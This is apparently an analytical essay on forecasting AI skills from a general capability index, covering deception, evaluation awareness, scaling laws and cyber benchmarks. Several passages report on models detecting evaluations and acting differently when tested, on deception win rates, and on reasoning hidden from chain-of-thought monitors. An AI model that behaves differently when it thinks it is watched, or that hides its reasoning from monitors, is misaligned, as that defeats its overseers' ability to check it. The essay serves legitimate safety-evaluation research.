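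A model that is honest under pressure isn't necessarily bad at deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK honesty scores with how often they won as impostors in a game of deception. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had high honesty scores but about average win rates, whereas poor deceivers would have won less than most. Twelve models are too few to estimate the relationship well, but these two are reason enough not to infer how well a model can deceive from how honest it tends to be.

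*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four inclinations in AI models, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Models with similar capability profiles differed in these inclinations, and the differences predictably affected how well the models did on tasks.

Inclinations also need a different kind of scale. The curve behind the ECI assumes that more capability always raises the expected score, but too much caution can ruin a task as easily as too little. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each test item a range of suitable values for the inclination, outside which a model is expected to do worse. Researchers can move a model along the scale, from −3 to +3, by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). This means that a score for an inclination describes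 a model under particular instructions, which a developer can rewrite without retraining it.

If situational awareness closely tracked the index, forecasters could better estimate when models will be able to scheme, but not whether they will try to.

### Situational awareness and general capability

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) treats evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, as one component of situational awareness. The Situational Awareness Dataset, a standard source of questions, includes prompts that a model must classify as coming from a test or from ordinary use.

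*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 models on four kinds of awareness: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Its situational category covers causal reasoning and planning as well as whether a model can recognise its current stage of testing or use. A high score in that category could therefore reflect ordinary reasoning ability.

Larger and more advanced models tended to do better overall, but Li and colleagues argue that awareness is a distinct capability. Their main example is DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, which have nearly the same rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. They report an awareness difference of 24.2, which can't be in percentage points because the best and worst of the 18 models are only 20.3 points apart. If it is a relative difference, the gap is about 12 to 16 points, which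 is still most of the range.

One pair chosen for its large gap is weak evidence of a separate ability, since some pairs will differ a lot on almost any two tests. The spread of the scores gives a more general picture. The standard deviation across models was 6.5 points for the overall score and between 6.8 and 9.6 for the four kinds of awareness. Taking 8.2 as typical of the four, their mean correlation *r* follows from

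$$6.5^2 = 8.2^2 \times \frac{1 + 3r}{4}, \qquad r \approx 0.5$$

The four kinds of awareness therefore tend to rise together, though less closely than most of the standard benchmarks described earlier. General progress could account for much of this correlation, because the models range from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5, and Li and colleagues didn't adjust for date, size or family.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

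*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about causes because it compares base models with instruction-tuned versions from the same family. The study tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 conversations that came from either evaluations or real use. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

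Instruction tuning raised the evaluation awareness score by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, whereas a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of only about 0.07. At that rate, matching the largest gain, which was for Gemma 2 9B, would take roughly a 270-fold increase in size. Turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode made no reliable difference. Two models with the same pretraining can therefore differ considerably in evaluation awareness because of their post-training. Part of the gap may arise because instruction tuning also helps models handle the question format.

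Nayan and colleagues also used a second set of prompts that combined each purpose (testing or real use) with each style (benchmark or casual), so style no longer revealed purpose. On these prompts, the score of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and no model scored above 0.622. Most of the models had apparently learned what benchmark questions look like, so training data that contains many benchmarks could raise both capability scores and apparent evaluation awareness.

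They also correlated six measures related to evaluation awareness across the models. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. Models that were better at detecting evaluations changed their behaviour less when the researchers reframed harmful requests, for example as hypothetical ones (−0.79). The correlation was −0.77 after adjusting for model size and −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone. Neither check accounts for how much safety training each model received, which could have both improved detection and made refusals more consistent.

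*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 instruction-tuned models with up to 70 billion parameters using probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a prompt belongs to a test. The probes worked better on larger models. The main analysis excluded Qwen models, partly because of reports that benchmark questions had contaminated their training data. Probe scores for those models did not rise with size as expected.

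The study also used the best probe from any layer of each model, which gives larger models more chances of a high score because they usually have more layers. Nayan and colleagues used a similar method on questions from the same dataset, and their highest score, 0.86, came from a model with only 1 billion parameters. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. In Nayan and colleagues' data, probe scores were essentially unrelated to how well the models' answers identified evaluations (correlation −0.11).

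### What a residual analysis would need

None of these comparisons adjusts for release date, and only one adjusts a correlation for size:

| Study | Models | Size or compute | Family or type of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safetywashing* | 26 chat models | Correlated separately | Base and chat models analysed separately |
| *The MASK Benchmark* | 27 | Used as the predictor | Families pooled |
| *AwarenessBench* | 18 | No adjustment | Families pooled |
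| *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably* | 15 | Used as the predictor | Instruction-tuned models only |
| *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* | 37 | Adjusted for in one correlation | Base and tuned versions compared |

A better test would ask whether the index still predicts situational awareness among models of the same age and family. For model *m* in family *f*, a suitable regression is

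$$\text{awareness}_m = a + b\,\text{index}_m + c\,\text{date}_m + d\,\text{tuned}_m + u_f + e_m$$

Here *tuned* is 1 for instruction-tuned models and 0 for base models, *u* is the family's average advantage, and *e* is the residual. The coefficient *b* measures how much awareness changes with the index when date, tuning and family stay the same. The index should exclude any test of situational awareness.

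The data would need several models from each generation. If a dataset contains only the best model of each period, the index and release date might correlate at 0.95, which makes the standard error of *b* about 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. Adding small and medium-sized models might lower that correlation to 0.7 and the multiplier to 1.4. It also limits range restriction. Each family needs at least two models in the data, because the family term absorbs everything about a model that is the only one from its family.

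The sample would also have to be larger than in most of these studies. A researcher needs about 29 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a partial correlation of 0.3. If the models were related, the researcher would need more.

Repeated measurements matter because subtracting the index's prediction removes much of the signal but none of the noise. Suppose awareness correlates with the index at 0.9, and measurement error makes up 10% of the variance in awareness scores. The index explains 81% of the variance, and more than half of the remaining 19% is error. Averaging four versions of the test would reduce the error to 2.5% of the original variance, or about a fifth of what would then remain.

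The versions should use different wording, because repeating the same wording would repeat any error it causes. When Nayan and colleagues paraphrased questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset in neutral terms, 13 of 36 models did significantly worse. Telling models they were being tested lowered detection scores for 21 of 35 models and raised them for the other 14.

### A skill tied to pretraining

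Some safety-relevant skills may depend on one input much more than the capability index does. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models whose base models predict text better are better at reasoning without writing out their steps, which leaves monitors nothing to read.

General capability depends on more than text prediction. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Among these models, ECI scores still rose over time, at about 52% of the pace of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading closed models.

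If pretraining improvements account for about half of the index's growth, and developers stopped improving pretraining but kept improving everything else at the same rate, the index would keep rising at about half its usual speed. A skill that depended only on text prediction would stop improving, so a forecast based on the index would overestimate it.

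## Predicting whether a skill will keep tracking the index

A forecast can be right even when the explanation behind it is wrong. In the ten-skill model described earlier, the average of the ten scores correlates at 0.89 with an eleventh skill, although the skills share nothing except compute. Someone who wrongly believed that one ability drove all eleven skills would make the same forecasts as someone who knew that compute did. Both would be accurate as long as developers kept adding compute and changed nothing else.

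### The Lucas critique

Economists faced this problem when they used forecasting models to judge policies. The main models of the early 1970s implied that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such models could forecast the next few quarters well and still be worthless for comparing policies.

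In one of his examples, firms can't tell at first whether a higher price reflects general inflation or more demand for their own goods, so they produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. Suppose everyone expects 2% inflation, and each unexpected percentage point raises output by half a percent. A year of 4% inflation then raises output by 1%. But if the government keeps inflation at 4% for good, firms come to expect it, and output returns to normal. A line fitted to the earlier years would still predict the extra 1%.

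Lucas's argument depends on people changing their decisions when policy changes. In AI, developers similarly change which skills they train for as customers' demands change. Lucas also noted that relationships can drift for other reasons, such as new technology, which in AI includes new training methods.

Reasoning models are an example. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the non-reasoning models that set ECI records. For mid-December 2024, the line's 90% prediction interval for the next record ran from 129.0 to 139.2. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released that week, scored 142.7. The interval accounted for ordinary scatter around the trend, but not for the effect of a new training method.

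The relationship between the index and a skill can also change at such a time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% that October. If both estimates are right, each doubling of the time horizon has since come with about 36% more index points than before (1.9 / 1.4 = 1.36). This ratio is rough because the two changes came six months apart.

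### A break hidden by a high correlation

Suppose an index rises by one point with each release, from 1 to 20. A skill matches the index exactly up to release 16 and then stays at 16, perhaps because developers have stopped training it. The correlation across all 20 releases is still 0.99. Even if the skill never improved again, the correlation would be 0.90 after 30 releases, because early models would still score lower than late ones on both measures.

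Recent residuals and slopes reveal the break much sooner:

| Release | Skill | Residual from a line fitted to releases 1–16 | Slope over the last five releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 17 | 16 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 18 | 16 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 19 | 16 | −3 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 16 | −4 | 0.0 |

How far a release falls from the line depends on which releases the line is fitted to. A line fitted to all 20 releases is flatter because it includes those after the break. Release 17 then lies slightly above the line, and release 20 is only 2.3 points below it.

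Real scores are noisy, which delays detection. If the skill scores contain random error with a standard deviation of one point, the average gap from the old line typically becomes statistically significant at the third release after the break, or at the sixth if the standard deviation is two points. These figures assume the researcher already suspects a break at release 16. Searching for a break at every possible date produces more false alarms, so it requires stronger evidence.

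Few releases are available. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models uses 13 record-setting releases over 21 months, or about one every 53 days. At that rate, collecting data on three releases takes about five months and six takes about ten, even if someone tests the skill on every one. Adding smaller models would provide more data, but their scores might differ for reasons unrelated to the break.

Lucas described how economic forecasters shifted their predictions by the average of their recent errors to cope with drifting relationships. In the 20-release example, the old line predicts a skill of 21 for release 21. Subtracting the latest error of 4 gives 17, one point too high. The same correction gives 26 for release 30, ten points too high. Forecasters can therefore predict well in the short term even when the slope they rely on is wrong.

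A better method estimates the slopes before and after the break separately. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic fits a two-piece line to its internal version of the index to detect acceleration over time. The same method would work for a skill plotted against the index.

### Observational scaling laws

Forecasts based on general capability have often worked well. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 base models from 21 families, which are sets of models built in the same way at different sizes. The first principal component of the models' scores on eight standard benchmarks captured nearly 80% of the variance. Within each family, this component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which explained more than 90% of the component's variance.

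They describe the relationship for model *m* in family *f* as

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

where *S* is the model's capability and *C* its training compute. The values of *θ* and *ν* differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. An S-shaped curve, shared by all families, then converts capability into a score on the task of interest. (Ruan and colleagues used three components for most predictions, so *S* is usually a set of three numbers.)

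To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. Some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words, were ones on which earlier researchers had seen sudden jumps in performance. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those from compute alone. The method also accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the scores of much weaker models. In May 2024 they published their fitted curves, and that September they checked them against 20 newer models. The predictions for the tasks with sudden jumps were still accurate.

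These predictions held for models beyond the range of the original data, but they don't show which explanation of the correlations is right. Models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so their scores would rise together whether they reflected one ability or several separate abilities that all depend on compute.

The R² values are also weaker evidence of a linear relationship than they look, because many model families contain only a few sizes. Suppose three models are evenly spaced in log compute and score 0, 1 and 3 on the component. The second gain is twice the first, but a straight line fitted to the scores still has an R² of 0.96.

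In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested part of this approach on newer models. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two factors explained over 90% of the variance where the data were complete. They then predicted the other scores of 27 models, using only data from before each model's release and five of its own scores, with a median error of 4.83 points. This is good evidence that benchmark scores remain closely related in new models. The method needs five scores from the new model, so it can fill in missing results but can't forecast the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet.

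Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied the best scores developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98% of models with that much compute fall below. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. The main exception was competition mathematics, where newer models kept exceeding the old boundary.

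Even the stable results cover only one quarter ahead. Including compute in the boundary also helped less than one might expect, reducing the average error in that share from 3.6 to 2.2 percentage points across all six benchmarks.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods on past data from 38 models. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of capability and then used it to predict the score. They then used one of the two-step methods to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They predicted that at the start of 2026, agents with little task-specific setup would score 54% and the best agents would score 87%. They warned that the forecast might be too low because it did not account for models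 using increasing amounts of compute to answer, as reasoning models do.

Other research finds less regularity. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that in most cases, performance on a specific task doesn't scale predictably, and that a task that scales predictably in one experimental setup may not in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. It also reports that pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text) corresponds closely to capability across model sizes and architectures, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. This condition fits Lucas's argument, since new training data is one of the most common changes developers make.

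### Claude Mythos Preview and software exploits

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index, using a modified version of the ECI method. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead (1 to 5). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

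It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also ahead in general capability. Epoch AI's published ECI data don't include it, but they include Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released in June. Fable 5 scored 162.5, almost exactly on trend for its release date. If Mythos Preview was already that capable in April, it was three points above the general trend, or about two and a half months ahead. Its lead in exploiting flaws would then be more than twice as large, but this comparison is quite uncertain because the interval for that lead goes down to three months.

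Whether a model breaks the trend also depends on which models are used to fit the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale. Naam found that Mythos Preview broke the trend for Anthropic's own models but not the trend across developers, because earlier Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes that this analysis is meaningful.

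Differences in testing explain some of the early disagreement about Mythos Preview. Some evaluators tested an earlier version that was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they could barely distinguish the two models.

All-or-nothing scoring probably doesn't explain the jump. Much of the gain came from four sets of tests, and two of them, ExploitBench and the UK institute's simulated networks, give credit for partial progress.

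Either targeted training or a general improvement in programming that mattered especially for exploits could explain the lead. GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the cyber trend, although its general score was 1.5 points below the general trend. Two developers moving ahead in the same month suggests a shared cause, such as more training on long programming tasks, but doesn't identify it.

Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence for a jump in it is confounded. Among 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to find flaws, so the organisations may have searched much more. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited and had reportedly already been through several AI scanners, found just one minor flaw with Mythos Preview.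 To separate the model's skill from the extra spending, researchers would need to run older and newer models on the same code with the same budget.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and goals by playing, and it scores higher if it needs fewer actions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, two models had scored above 70% on the standard setup.

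| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Standard setup | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 158.7 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | – | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures come from Epoch AI, OpenAI and ARC Prize, except for the November scores on the standard setup, which Mowshowitz reports.

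The choice of setup has a large effect on scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the setup kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old messages. The standard setup discarded the reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. ARC Prize defended the standard setup as a fair way to compare developers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

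Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% mixes a change of model with a change in the software around it. On the standard setup, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so a change of setup can't explain that 55-point gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the remaining 37 points, from 62.7% to 99.9%, to the software.

Even under the standard setup, a model's score can vary with reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. A forecast for this test has to specify the model, the setup and the reasoning effort.

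The record index score rose about 15 points, from 158.6 when the test came out to 174 in November, compared with about 9 points at the earlier pace. As a rough comparison, a 15-point rise on the older ARC-AGI test's S-shaped curve would take a model from 1% to about 19%. Reaching 79% would require a curve nearly twice as steep. A curve that steep is plausible for a test in which a model must discover the rules before it can make much progress, so a threshold could explain a large part of the jump.

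General capability doesn't fully explain scores on specific skills. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were half a point apart on the index, well within the margin of error, but 22 percentage points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that gap may be due to the test setup. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's already had.

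Results on the older tests in the series aren't enough to predict whether a skill will keep tracking the index either. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small at 84% and 82% on ARC-AGI-2, but at 72% and 3% on ARC-AGI-3. The list mixes setups, which may exaggerate the difference.

New training may also have contributed. ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra's notes as unusually precise, with a compact notation for rules and plans. On the standard setup, a model relies on its notes to remember what it learned, so better note-taking alone could raise its score. But GPT-6 Astra also scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when both could keep their reasoning, which suggests a broader improvement. Developers may also have trained models on similar games once the test became well known, and outsiders can't easily check this.

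### What correlations cannot settle

#### New training methods

Past scores can't show a method's effect on the index or the skill if no model in the data used that method. The most direct test would be to apply the method to several base models and measure the index and the skill before and after. If the method raised the index by five points and the skill by the amount that a five-point rise normally predicts, the old relationship would still hold.

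Outsiders can at least watch for early signs that the relationship is changing. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new kind of training would put more models above their boundary than expected. If the boundary is set so that 98% of models fall at or below it, about four of 200 unrelated new models should exceed it. If 15 did, the boundary would almost certainly have moved. Fine-tunes of one base model would be weaker evidence, because they could all exceed the boundary for the same reason.

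#### Targeted training and suppression

A developer can raise or lower one skill without changing the index much. Records of what went into training would help predict whether a skill will keep tracking the index, as would transfer experiments like those described earlier.

A low score can mean either that a model lacks a skill or that it has learned not to use it. Suppose two models score 10% on a test of hacking, and a few hundred training examples raise one to 60% and the other to 12%. The first probably had most of the skill already. Forecasters would need similar checks for situational awareness, because developers might suppress it in only some models.

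#### Thresholds

If a task requires a model to get ten steps right, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the whole task. Measuring success on individual steps or giving partial credit would show the progress earlier. ExploitBench, for example, scores 16 levels of access that an attacker could gain.

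For multiple-choice tests, the probability a model assigns to the correct answer can be more informative than its accuracy. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how closely performance on each question followed training compute. On a school science test, the probability of the correct answer, out of everything the model could have written, correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The share fell to 40% when they counted only the probabilities of the listed options, and further when they used accuracy. A model can assign a higher probability to the right answer than before and still choose a wrong one, if the wrong one's probability has grown more.

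#### Levels beyond the sampled range

Different curves can fit the same data and then diverge. Suppose one skill can eventually reach 100% and another can reach only 50%:

| Index | Score if the maximum is 100% | Score if the maximum is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 145 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 150 | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| 170 | 88% | 47% |

If the data only went up to 150, ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting curves that always approach 100% as capability rises, but the 100% maximum is an assumption.

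Independent evidence about the highest achievable score can help. ExploitGym tests the ability to exploit real software flaws, and its creators estimated that only 60–70% of those flaws allow a full exploit under the default settings. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score.

Harder tests are also necessary. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitBench can't measure further improvement, but ExploitGym can, since GPT-6 Astra scored only 42.4% on it.

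Forecasts published before a model's release provide the clearest test of extrapolation. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, predicted an ECI of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, just inside the upper limit, although the comparison is slightly inexact because Epoch AI changed its statistical method. At the original rate of five index points per doubling of time horizon, the six extra points correspond to a time horizon 2.3 times as long. A time-horizon forecast based on this trend could therefore have been too low by that factor even if the relationship between time horizon and the index had not changed.
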